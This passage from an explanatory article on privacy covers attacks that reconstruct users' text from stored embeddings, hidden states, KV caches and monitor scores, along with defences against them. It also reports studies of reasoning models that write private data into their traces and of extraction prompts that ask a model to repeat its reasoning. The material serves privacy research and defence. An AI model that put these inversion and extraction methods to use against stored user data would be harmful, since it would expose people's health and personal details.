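| Zero2Text | None | About 2,180 per text | No | ROUGE-L of about 26 on OpenAI models |
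| Masked diffusion | Two million | None | Yes | 13.1% exact match |
| vec2vec with ZSinvert | None | None to the unknown model | Yes, on unpaired embeddings | Some information about up to 80% of emails |

The results come from different texts and measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. An attacker with query access can also make the paired examples for vec2text and masked diffusion, as the 2023 researchers did.

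### What longer texts still give away

Long passages are hard to recover exactly, partly because every additional token is another chance for an error. An attack that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would exactly recover 72% of 32-token texts (0.99³²) but only 44% of 81-token texts (0.99⁸¹).

Vec2text's results on ada-002 fell faster than that. Its 60.9% exact match at 32 tokens is equivalent to about 98.5% accuracy per token. At that accuracy, it would have recovered about 28% of 81-token passages exactly, but it recovered 8.0%. The calculation is rough because errors tend to cluster, but it suggests that the attack also became less accurate on individual tokens. A longer text has to fit into an embedding of the same size, and the attacker has many more possible texts to search through.

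An attack can miss most of the wording and still recover the topic, because developers train embedding models to place texts on the same topic close together. When Jha and colleagues ran vec2vec on an email with the subject line "Enron Bashing on Frontline", the reconstruction misspelled the company's name but mentioned an employee complaint to the public. Another email announced that an expense report was ready for approval, and its reconstruction began with an upcoming expense statement. Neither result would count as a match, but both would help someone decide which emails to look at more closely.

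Details such as names are recovered less reliably. Chen and colleagues compared the names, dates and numbers in the original texts with those in ALGEN's reconstructions. On embeddings from OpenAI, the F1 score was 34 for organisations, 14 for dates and 22 overall. In a 2023 test on clinical notes, Vec2text recovered 89% of patients' full names, but it used much more training data and the notes were only 32 tokens long. These results do not establish a single recovery rate for names. An attacker may not need to recover the name if the database stores Ana's account number next to the embedding.

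Someone who already has a list of possibilities can embed each one and see which is closest to the stolen embedding, without reconstructing the text. Suppose a thief wants to know what condition Ana has. They embed "Ana Ruiz has epilepsy" and get (2, 1, 1), then embed "Ana Ruiz has diabetes" and get (1, 2, 1). The similarities to her stolen embedding, (2, 1, 2), are 0.95 and 0.82, so epilepsy is the better guess, found with two queries and no training.

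Jha and colleagues tried the same comparison on 8,192 patient records, with a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the same model had embedded both, the ten closest descriptions included at least one correct disease for 76% to 100% of the records, depending on the model. A record could have several correct diseases, and an attacker would not know which of the ten descriptions were right, so the method produces only a shortlist of possible diseases. But the attacker can embed the list once and use it on every record in the database. If the attacker had to translate the record embeddings with vec2vec first, the rate fell to between 9% and 36% for models built on different underlying networks.

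A close match also does not show who has the disease, since a question about a sister's epilepsy could score as high as one about Ana's own. An attacker who suspects the exact wording can guess much more precisely, because the same text run through the same model gives essentially the same embedding, with a similarity of 1. An employer who had heard a rumour about Ana's message could check it this way.

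### Defences and their cost to search

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each number in an embedding before storing it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues found that with λ, which sets the size of this noise, at 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while vec2text's reconstruction score fell to about 13% of its original value. Seputis and Langerak saw the same pattern on five collections of texts, but warn that the noise needs careful tuning because too much ruins the search. In both studies, the attacker had trained on embeddings without noise. An attacker who added similar noise to the training examples might learn to allow for it.

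There is also reason to doubt that noise protects against other attacks, because the right text usually still scores higher than a wrong guess. Noise at λ = 0.01 moves a GTR-base embedding with a length of 1 by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. A wrong guess with a similarity of 0.99 is only 0.14 away from the right text, so the noise is twice as large as the difference that vec2text's corrector has to detect. But the noise points in a random direction, so it lowers the similarity of every candidate by about the same proportion. On average, the right text would score 0.96 and the wrong guess 0.95.

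This is why search still works on the noisy embeddings, and it also helps attackers who compare candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that noise stopped ZSinvert only at levels where search failed too. By the same reasoning, someone with a list of diseases could still test each one against Ana's noisy embedding.

Rounding the numbers, known as quantisation, has a similar effect without a noise setting to tune. Seputis and Langerak rounded GTR-base embeddings to 8 bits per number and measured search quality with nDCG@10, which rates the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 1. The nDCG@10 score changed by no more than 0.005 on any of the five collections. Vec2text's reconstruction score fell by more than half on four of them, but by only a quarter on Quora questions, which are about as long as Ana's message.

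Rounding also leaves more than enough bits to encode the text. A GTR-base embedding rounded to 8 bits per dimension has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, nearly 13 times the 479 bits that a 32-token text needs at most. Seputis and Langerak point out that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings and perhaps recover some of the lost detail.

Another approach is to apply a secret transformation to every embedding, such as reordering its numbers. If the system reorders each query in the same way, the search results stay the same. For example, swapping the first and last numbers of Ana's (2, 1, 2) and the later question's (1, 2, 2) gives (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and their similarity is still 8 / 9. Multiplying embeddings by a secret matrix is more general, but it can change the similarities and therefore the search results.

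Chen and colleagues tested noise and both versions as defenses against ALGEN. The table gives their results for ada-002. They trained a classifier on the protected embeddings rather than measuring search quality. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Defence | ALGEN's ROUGE-L | Classifier accuracy |
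|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 74.5% |
| Secret matrix | 31.7 | 64.5% |
| Secret reordering | 33.9 | 72.0% |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | 35.6 | 67.0% |
| Noise, λ = 0.05 | 20.6 | 49.5% |
| Noise, λ = 0.1 | 18.7 | 44.0% |

Random embeddings scored 12.4, so the secret transformations removed only a small part of what ALGEN could recover. ALGEN calculates its conversion matrix from leaked pairs, so if the stored embeddings are reordered, the matrix also reverses the reordering. The noise level that had nearly stopped vec2text also made little difference, presumably because ALGEN didn't recover the finest details even without noise.

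A secret transformation should work better against an attacker with no leaked pairs. ZSinvert and candidate guessing compare the stolen embedding with new ones from the public model, and the comparison fails if the numbers are in a different order. However, vec2vec might be able to handle the reordered embeddings as it would those of another unknown model. Jha and colleagues did not test this.

Local differential privacy is a more formal way to add noise. It limits how easily anyone can tell from a protected embedding which of two similar texts it came from. The limit is called ε, and a smaller ε means more noise. Chen and colleagues tried values from 1 to 12, and ALGEN's ROUGE-L on ada-002 fell to between 11 and 13. That is no better than its score on random embeddings, so the remaining score is not evidence of a leak. They still count the defence as a failure, partly because the attack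 kept more than a quarter of its original score.

Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text withstands the same kind of protection, but they used much less noise. Their strongest setting was an ε of 0.25 for each of the embedding's 1,536 numbers, or 384 in total, compared with at most 12 in the ALGEN tests. Even that noise cut Zero2Text's ROUGE-L on medical texts from 25.6 to below 14.

Neither study shows how much this protection reduces search quality. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers worked almost as well as before at ε = 12, but a classifier can average out noise over many training examples. A search compares one noisy embedding with one query, so the noise may reduce its quality far more.

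Encryption avoids this trade-off because decrypting an embedding restores the exact numbers, so search quality stays the same. It protects a stolen disk or backup unless the thief also has the key. It doesn't stop the operator or an insider with the key from reading the embeddings, or a court from ordering the operator to decrypt them. An ordinary vector database has to decrypt the embeddings to search them, so anyone who breaks into the running system may see them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but it is much slower.

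Access control does not change the embeddings either. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the access and retention rules that would suit the original text. Zhang and colleagues advise data owners to treat a leak of embeddings as a leak of the documents.

An operator could also keep the name of its embedding model secret, so that a thief does not know which to query. *Embedding Inference Attack* shows how someone might identify the model from the search results. The attacker sends a query to the service and runs the same query through several likely models on a copy of the same documents, then rules out any model that returns different documents than the service did. The attack needs a list that includes the right model and a public document collection, so it would not work directly on a store of private conversations. Someone who already has the stolen embeddings can at least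 rule out any model whose embeddings have a different length.

Once Ana has deleted a conversation, the operator can avoid all these compromises by erasing the embedding along with the message. This doesn't reduce search quality, because searches should no longer return her message.

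## Can stored hidden states be turned back into the prompt?

A sentence embedding represents a whole message as one list of numbers. A single layer's hidden states include one list per token, so Ana's 15-token message produces 15 lists. If an operator saves them, for instance because a safety monitor reads them, an attacker who obtains them has far more data for reconstructing the message than an embedding would provide.

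The order of the lists also helps an attacker. A chat model processes text from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The state for "Ana" would be the same whatever she wrote next. An attacker can therefore work out the first token from the first state, then use it to work out the second. An attacker can't start this way with a sentence embedding, since all of its numbers depend on the whole text.

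### Do different prompts ever give the same state?

If two prompts produced identical states, nobody could tell which of them the user had typed. This seems possible, because some steps inside a language model discard information. One of them rescales every list to a standard size, for example, so lists that differ only in size come out the same. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that whole prompts nevertheless almost never collide:

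if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability 1

Here s and s′ are two prompts, θ stands for the model's weights, and r(s; θ) is the final layer's hidden state at the last token of s. The probability is over the random weights at the start of training. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

The proof concerns which weights would give two different prompts the same hidden state. Each step of the model's calculation is real-analytic in the weights, meaning that near any point it exactly equals a power series. The squared distance between the two prompts' states is therefore real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like single points on a line.

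In a model with one weight, θ, one prompt might have the state θ² and another the state 3θ − 2. These states are equal only if θ is 1 or 2. If θ is chosen at random from all real numbers between 0 and 10, the probability of getting exactly 1 or 2 is zero.

The proof still has to rule out that the distance between the two prompts' hidden states is zero for all weights. One set of weights that separates the prompts is enough, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts first differ at the fourth token, for example, the constructed weights make the last position copy its information from the fourth. Because there are finitely many possible prompts, there are finitely many pairs, and all their collision sets together still have no volume.

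Training changes the weights, but the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method. Each step can only stretch or bend a region of possible weights. Apart from exceptions of measure zero, it can't flatten the region into a set without volume.

The theorem applies to models that process text from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their activation functions must be real-analytic, as the common GELU is. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training step sizes must be between 0 and 1. A developer could still create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens the same vector.

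The proof also treats weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the proof doesn't cover low-precision training or the common practice of clipping large updates. We therefore need experiments as well as the proof to determine whether real models have collisions.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through six models and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted states less than 0.000001 apart as a collision and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion further pairs. These tests cover only a tiny share of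 all possible prompts, but the researchers deliberately included some of the hardest to tell apart.

Some different prompts end up with identical stored states (collisions) if an operator rounds the states heavily to save space. Von Strauss rounded the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. Prompts whose last-token states collide may still have different states at earlier positions.

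### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, "I", "have" and "epilepsy", and an attacker has stolen the states (2, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 0). The attacker also has the model's weights, so they can compute the state that each candidate token would produce.

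| Stolen state | Text recovered so far | State if next token is "I" | If "have" | If "epilepsy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (none) | **(2, 1)** | (0, 3) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 4) | I | (3, 3) | **(1, 4)** | (2, 0) |
| (5, 0) | I have | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | **(5, 0)** |

One candidate matches in each row, and the matches spell "I have epilepsy". Finding them takes at most 3 × 3 = 9 checks, while testing complete three-token texts could take 3³ = 27. The gap widens quickly with length. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with published weights, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A 20-token prompt therefore needs at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 checks, while testing complete prompts of that length could take about 10⁹⁴.

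SIPIT usually needs far fewer checks. It calculates how the input would have to change to bring the model's state closer to the stolen one, and tries tokens in that direction first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on the smallest GPT-2 model with 100 prompts of 20 tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each on one graphics processor. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took about 65 minutes per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so the method does not rely on the text making sense.

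SIPIT can find the right token even if the stolen state is slightly off, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after rounding the models' weights, but not the stored states, to 4 bits. SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. Each prompt took about two minutes on Mistral-7B and nine on Llama-3.1-8B.

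Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant to see where recovery goes wrong. Their search can settle on a list of numbers that doesn't belong to any token. After the search ends, the method runs the nearest real tokens through the model to find one that reproduces the stolen state. They tested the method on ten-token web texts with the smallest GPT-2 model. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

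The tokens that failed most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the model gives such tokens very similar vectors, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive vectors. Common words also appear more often, so the raw counts probably exaggerate the difference. Still, early attacks on sentence embeddings showed the reverse pattern, recovering mostly common words. In Ana's message, an error would be more likely in "my" than in "epilepsy".

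An attacker can also tell whether the recovery worked. A correct token reproduces the stolen state almost perfectly, while a wrong one causes a mismatch that carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. Vec2text's similarity scores are a much weaker signal of success.

### Why a unique record can still be hard to reverse

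A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. In practice no two texts share a code, yet nobody can calculate a text from its code. If an operator kept only a hash of Ana's message, an attacker would have to guess all 15 tokens correctly before learning that any of them was right.

Now suppose the operator kept a hash of her first token, another of her first two tokens, and so on up to 15. The attacker could try every token in the vocabulary against the first hash, then use the result to solve the second. The hash function would be just as strong as before, but the attacker could check one token at a time. SIPIT works because a full set of hidden states allows the same approach. The injectivity theorem guarantees only a single right answer.

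If the operator keeps only the hidden state at the last token, the theorem still applies but SIPIT doesn't. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested decoders on 32-token passages with the smallest GPT-2 model. A decoder trained on the states at every position recovered 94% of the passages exactly, while one trained on the last state alone recovered none exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right.

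In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) argues that a model should count as invertible only if someone can find a working inverse with a realistic amount of computing. He set the limit at about 24 hours on a current graphics processor. In that time, his decoders recovered about 35% of the tokens in a 16-token text from its last hidden state, for both a Llama model and a Qwen model, but only between 5% and 6% for 512-token texts. A similar decoder recovered 4.7% from a smaller, untrained model, so the figure for long texts may mostly reflect guesses at common tokens.

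The last state is large enough to hold the text. Badger also trained models specifically to store their input in one vector, and a decoder recovered 99.6% of the tokens in 256-token texts from the best model's vectors. A chat model has less need to store everything in its last state, because it can also use the earlier ones. A decoder with more training might still recover more from the last state.

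### Longer prompts and larger models

The SIPIT tests used short prompts, but full sets of hidden states can also reveal much longer ones. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, attacked models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method adjusts a set of input vectors until they produce the stolen states, then looks up the nearest token for each vector. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token F1 of 87. This score is for a single prompt, which was about 200 times as long as those in the main SIPIT test.

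Dong and colleagues also considered an outside safety auditor who receives hidden states but doesn't have the model's weights. The auditor runs their own texts through the service, collects the hidden states, and trains a second model to translate them back into text. This attack reached a token F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough to protect prompts from someone who can get hidden states for texts they choose. A thief who has only a stolen file normally can't get those states from a closed model.

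The researchers tried four defences, including rounding the states and adding noise to them. None stopped the attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

### What a KV cache gives away

Services are more likely to keep a KV cache than a full set of hidden states. The keys and values in it are hidden states multiplied by the model's weight matrices. *Shadow in the Cache* reports how well its three attacks recovered 1,000 real chat prompts from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

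One attack reverses the multiplication that produces the keys and values. It works almost perfectly on the first layer of LLaMA-7B, an older model, because the input to that layer is each token's own vector. It recovers almost nothing from deeper layers, because their inputs also contain information from other tokens. Many newer models use smaller keys and values to save memory, which usually makes the multiplication impossible to reverse.

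Another attack, much like SIPIT, checks one token at a time. It tries the model's most probable tokens first and stops when one produces a cache entry much closer to the stolen one than the other candidates' entries are. With a fixed rule for what counts as close, the attack's ROUGE-L score was between 36 and 84, depending on the model and layer. When the attacker first calibrated the rule on known texts, the score was between 98 and 100 on all five models whose weights they had. The cache from any one of the layers tested was enough.

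The attack can work even if the attacker doesn't have the model's exact weights. Companies often fine-tune a published model, meaning they train it further on their own data. When the attacker had only the published base model, the calibrated attack on a fine-tuned version scored 87 on the first layer, 12 on a middle one and 48 on the last. But when the attacker used LLaMA-7B's weights on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B, which has different weights, the score was 5 or less.

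The attack that has the model repeat the cached text needs the cache from every layer, and its ROUGE-L was only 29 to 69 with the right model. But it takes one reply and no search. It can also work after software has dropped parts of the cache to save memory, while the token-by-token attack is disrupted by those gaps.

Operators often store and move these caches without encryption, because encrypting many gigabytes would slow down replies. *Shadow in the Cache* proposes a faster defence called KV-Cloak, which multiplies the cache by secret matrices and shuffles the entries within each block. It reduced the attacks' output to noise and usually added less than 1% to response times. Like encryption, it does not protect the cache from an operator who holds the key, in this case the secret matrices.

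*CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker who shares a cache with other customers can gradually work out someone else's prompt by repeatedly testing for cache matches, without having a copy of the cache. *Shadow in the Cache* is more sceptical, because common software shares caches in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who has to guess a whole block at once faces about 10⁸⁰ possibilities.

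Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on how much of the text the attacker already knows. A block of free text is nearly impossible to guess, but if only one word in a standard form is unknown, the attacker needs at most one guess per word in the vocabulary. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies run language models, found work in five venues concluding that KV caches leak the text they were computed from.

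### What smaller records still reveal

An operator could avoid most of these attacks by storing only the state at the last token, but a good deal of a short text can still be recovered from that state. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert it into vectors that a second language model can take as input, then used that model to reconstruct the text. For 16-token Wikipedia passages, the reconstructions scored between 45 and 64 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap regardless of order, depending on the models used.

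As texts get longer, their reconstructions lose the original wording faster than the topic. With one Llama model, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, fell from 46 at 16 tokens to 30 at 256. Topic preservation, scored by a language model, was 88 at 16 tokens and at least 68 for the longer texts. The details in a reconstruction can easily be wrong. For example, a passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was reconstructed as one about the 80th, with 14 films instead of 18.

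Zhao and colleagues also tested the network on short clinical summaries, although they had trained it only on Wikipedia. ROUGE-1 was still between 34 and 37, but some reconstructions contained invented facts, such as an implausible body mass index. An attacker with the last hidden state of Ana's message might learn that someone asked about an illness at work but be unable to trust the reconstructed diagnosis.

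An attacker who has the model's weights can also use the last state to confirm a guess, as with an embedding, by running likely messages through the model. Bell tested whether noise prevents this, using lists of 50,000 wrong candidates and 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise. No combination made the attacker fail at least half the time while keeping the model's top prediction the same at least half the time.

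Some systems average the states from all positions into one pooled vector. This removes the separate states that SIPIT needs, but it doesn't necessarily hide the text. For example, vec2text recovered most short passages from the embeddings of GTR-base, which also averages its states. That result doesn't apply to a chat model, because unlike GTR-base, it wasn't trained to make the average useful for search.

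A log of the model's output probabilities can also reveal the prompt. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different sets of these probabilities, and notes that trained models can often recover the prompt from them in practice. A log that keeps only the probability of each chosen token would reveal much less.

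A monitor's score is even smaller. A simple monitor multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get one number. Choosing one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, so a score stored with 16 bits has room for about one token and can't encode Ana's whole message.

A monitor's score, like a safety classifier's, can reveal the subject of a message. If the operator keeps a score for every token, the scores may also show where in the message the subject came up. Someone with the model and the monitor could then run a suspected message through both and compare the results with the stored scores. A mismatch would rule the guess out, and 15 matching scores would be strong evidence that it was right.

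## How much user data do reasoning traces repeat?

A reasoning trace is already text, so a search of the stored traces for "epilepsy" would find Ana's. An attacker who steals an embedding or a hidden state must first turn its numbers back into words. How much a trace reveals therefore depends on what the model wrote in it and who can open it.

Suppose that a few days after her first question, Ana asks the assistant to write an email asking her manager to move her from night shifts to day shifts. The assistant has saved her epilepsy as a memory, so the trace might read, "Ana has epilepsy and her employer doesn't know. Too little sleep can bring on seizures, which is probably why she wants to stop working nights. I should leave this out." The finished email only asks for day shifts. The trace repeats a fact from another conversation and adds an inferred reason for the request that Ana never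 stated. If she later deletes the first conversation and the memory entry, both remain in the second conversation's trace for as long as the service keeps that trace.

A careful answer can also reveal sensitive information. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether a second language model can infer the sensitive fact behind an assistant's reply from the reply alone. If the email also asked for a desk away from flickering lights, Ana's manager might infer the sensitive fact in the same way.

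### Why models write down private details

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) compared what 13 models, eight of them reasoning models, wrote in their traces with what they put in their answers. The researchers invented 20 users, each with a profile of 26 fields such as name, age and health conditions, and 8 scenarios such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. This gives 20 × 26 × 8 = 4,160 prompts. Each prompt contains a user's profile, a question about one field, and an instruction to use placeholders instead of personal details while reasoning. The model should share the field only if the scenario calls for it, as when a doctor, unlike a restaurant, may need the user's age.

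The reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of the traces contained real profile data, depending on the model, with six models between 49% and 55%. The lowest and highest rates were for s1 and s1.1, which have the same size and base model, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

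To find out why this happens, Green and colleagues read 100 of the traces that contained private data. In about three quarters of them, the model had written down the value in question, as in "The user's age is 34". Another 17% repeated several values. The researchers compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Every prompt in the test asks about a personal field, so the percentages don't show how often traces contain personal data when a user asks about something else.

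Leaks in the answers had other causes, most often that the model misjudged what the scenario called for. Longer reasoning reduced these leaks but put more private data in the traces. The researchers tested this on three models with 640 prompts. Whenever a model produced the end-of-reasoning marker before the trace reached a set length, their software replaced the marker with a phrase such as "But, wait", and it ended the reasoning at that length. Raising the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens improved the privacy score of the answers by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with private data rose by 12.35 points.

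Green and colleagues think the extra reasoning makes models reconsider their decisions to share data. The models become less likely to share anything, but they write out more of the data as they reason. Two of the three models also withheld more of the fields the task needed. An operator who checked only the answers would see privacy improve and miss the additional personal data in the stored traces.

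The researchers then tried removing the personal data from the traces. They paused each model after it had finished reasoning, replaced the data with placeholders, and let the model answer from the altered trace. The share of appropriate fields that the models gave fell by 8.1 points on average, and the privacy of their answers rose by only 3.1 points. The effect on usefulness varied widely, with two models losing 15 points and DeepSeek-R1 gaining 5.

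An operator who only wants a cleaner stored copy can avoid much of this problem by redacting the trace after the model answers. The problem may return if the model needs the redacted trace in a later turn.

Hiding the trace from the screen would not have fully protected the private details in it, because they can also get into the answer. The tested models kept reasoning after they had begun to answer in 5.6% of cases on average, and in 26% for s1. Deliberate extraction worked more often. Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat the reasoning, and compared the result with that of a similar instruction to repeat the prompt. In 24.7% of cases, the repeated reasoning contained at least one personal field that the repeated prompt did not.

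### How well can filters remove the details?

A filter that cleans traces has to recognise personal data first. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, measured how often models repeat such data and how well five filters catch it. Their basic measure of leakage is:

leakage = sensitive tokens repeated in the output / sensitive tokens in the prompt

The output includes both the trace and the answer. If a prompt contains a two-token name and an eight-token phone number, and the output repeats only the name, leakage is 2 / 10, or 20%.

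Each test gave a model one piece of invented personal data, then asked for it back. The researchers used 11 types of data and ran 100 tests per type on each of six models. On average, the models repeated the data in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 gave a social security number in 4% of tests with the direct question and in all of them with the reasoning prompt. OpenAI's o3 leaked least, but its average still rose from 17% to 64%.

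These figures probably reflect how models follow instructions more than how often they repeat data spontaneously, because both prompts ask for the data. The step-by-step prompt also tells the model to recall the earlier conversation, so some of the increase may come from its wording. Ahrend and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning. For most models, leakage jumped once any reasoning was allowed and then levelled off, whereas *Leaky Thoughts* found a steady rise.

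For the filters, the researchers weighted each type of data by the harm a leak could do. Names, sex, job titles and employers have a weight of 1. Birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and the network addresses of devices have a weight of 3, and credit card and social security numbers have a weight of 9. A filter gets an F1 score for each type, from 0 to 1, which combines how many leaks it catches with how often its warnings are right. The overall score is:

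risk-weighted F1 = sum of (weight × F1) / sum of weights

For example, a filter that scores 0.9 on names, 0.8 on phone numbers and 0.5 on card numbers would have a plain average of 0.73. Its risk-weighted score would be lower, at (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.5) / 13 = 0.60, because it does worst on card numbers, the most dangerous type.

| Filter | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 | Sensitive tokens left, as a share of the output |
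|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules, such as "contains @" | 41% | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| Classifier that looks at word frequencies | 32% | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items | 56% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 | 0.2% |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall, but GLiNER2 had the best risk-weighted score because it was better at finding card and social security numbers. The ranking also depended on which model produced the text. Claude Opus scored 0.998 on text from Llama 3.3 but only 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1, where the simple pattern rules came first with 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning rewords the data in ways that filters miss. An operator who switches to a new model would have to test the filter again. If another company runs the filter, that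 company also receives a copy of every trace it checks.

The 11 types don't include health information, so even a perfect filter of this kind would leave "[name] has epilepsy and her employer doesn't know" in Ana's trace. The account number stored beside it would still identify her. Operators who redact agents' logs face the same problem.

### Facts the user never gave

A filter that looks for copied text is even less likely to catch a conclusion that the model reached by itself. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 tasks to study such conclusions. In their opening example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for her manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. None of these shows much alone, but together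 they suggest that she is looking for another job. The expense report doesn't need that conclusion, and her manager shouldn't see it.

In every task, the model needs results from two to five tools to do the work, and those same results together support a sensitive conclusion. The researchers ran four models with reasoning switched on and scored the traces and answers separately. These are the results for all 4,000 pairs:

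| Where the sensitive conclusion appeared | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 2,855 | 71.4% |
| Trace only | 440 | 11.0% |
| Answer only | 402 | 10.1% |
| Neither | 303 | 7.6% |

An operator who checked only the answers would have missed the 440 cases in the second row. The third row shows that the trace available to the researchers doesn't always contain what the model worked out, so a trace free of user data doesn't guarantee that the answer is too.

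Here too, reasoning slightly reduced the share of answers that disclosed the sensitive conclusion, from 89.4% to 81.4% across the same four models. The best of three privacy instructions lowered the rate with reasoning to 69.8%. Qiao and colleagues designed each task so that a model could reach the sensitive conclusion, and they warn that their rates are not estimates for everyday use.

Ana's night-shift request is a similar case. She never wrote that her seizures were the reason for it, so there is no message containing that statement for the service to delete. An operator would have to find the trace by its meaning, or know which conversations and memories had gone into it.

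### Do newer models keep their traces cleaner?

The models in *Leaky Thoughts* and *Safer Reasoning Traces* date from 2025 or earlier. Three of the four models in the reasoning test by Qiao and colleagues are from 2026 (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash), but they did no better overall than the older Qwen3-32B. Of the four, DeepSeek-V4-Pro disclosed the conclusion least often in its answers (79%) but most often in its traces (90%).

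*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) tested several open model families, including Google's Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Each test gave a model the records of three invented people, such as patients at one hospital, and told it to discuss only the logged-in user's record. The user then tried to get someone else's data, sometimes by offering a wrong number and asking the model to correct it. In one case, Apertus wrote another patient's correct social security number in its reasoning trace before refusing the request.

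Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked data in the trace but not the answer. Reasoning cut the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that leaked a record from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked one when the trace was counted as well. The larger of the two Gemma 4 models leaked in only 3% of replies. These requests deliberately sought private data. The smallest Olmo 3 model also copied protected records into up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data, which may be more relevant to ordinary use.

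Another of these tests resembles what happens after a deletion. Otroshi Shahreza took conversations in which only the trace had leaked the other person's record, removed that record from the model's input, and left the earlier trace in place. He then asked the model what it had found. The small Olmo 3 model repeated part of the missing record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus in 2 of 22. The other five models did so in 2 of 398. Most models rarely repeated the deleted data, but the trace in their input still contained it.

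Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference in this study. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) found that such instructions helped the most capable models, while weaker ones needed extra training. Both results could hold, because the models that didn't follow the instruction in November were fairly small by current standards.

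*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what extra training can achieve. One of its tests is closer to Ana's case than the invented profiles are, because it uses conversations between users and chatbots, in which annotators had marked possibly private information. Six open models were told to disclose none of this information. Before training, the leak rate was between 80% and 99.6% in the traces and between 3% and 49% in the answers.

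The researchers assumed that the models leaked because they are bad at following any instruction while they reason. They trained the models on maths problems with instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein, but none about privacy. The software then used one set of trained adjustments to generate the trace and another to generate the answer.

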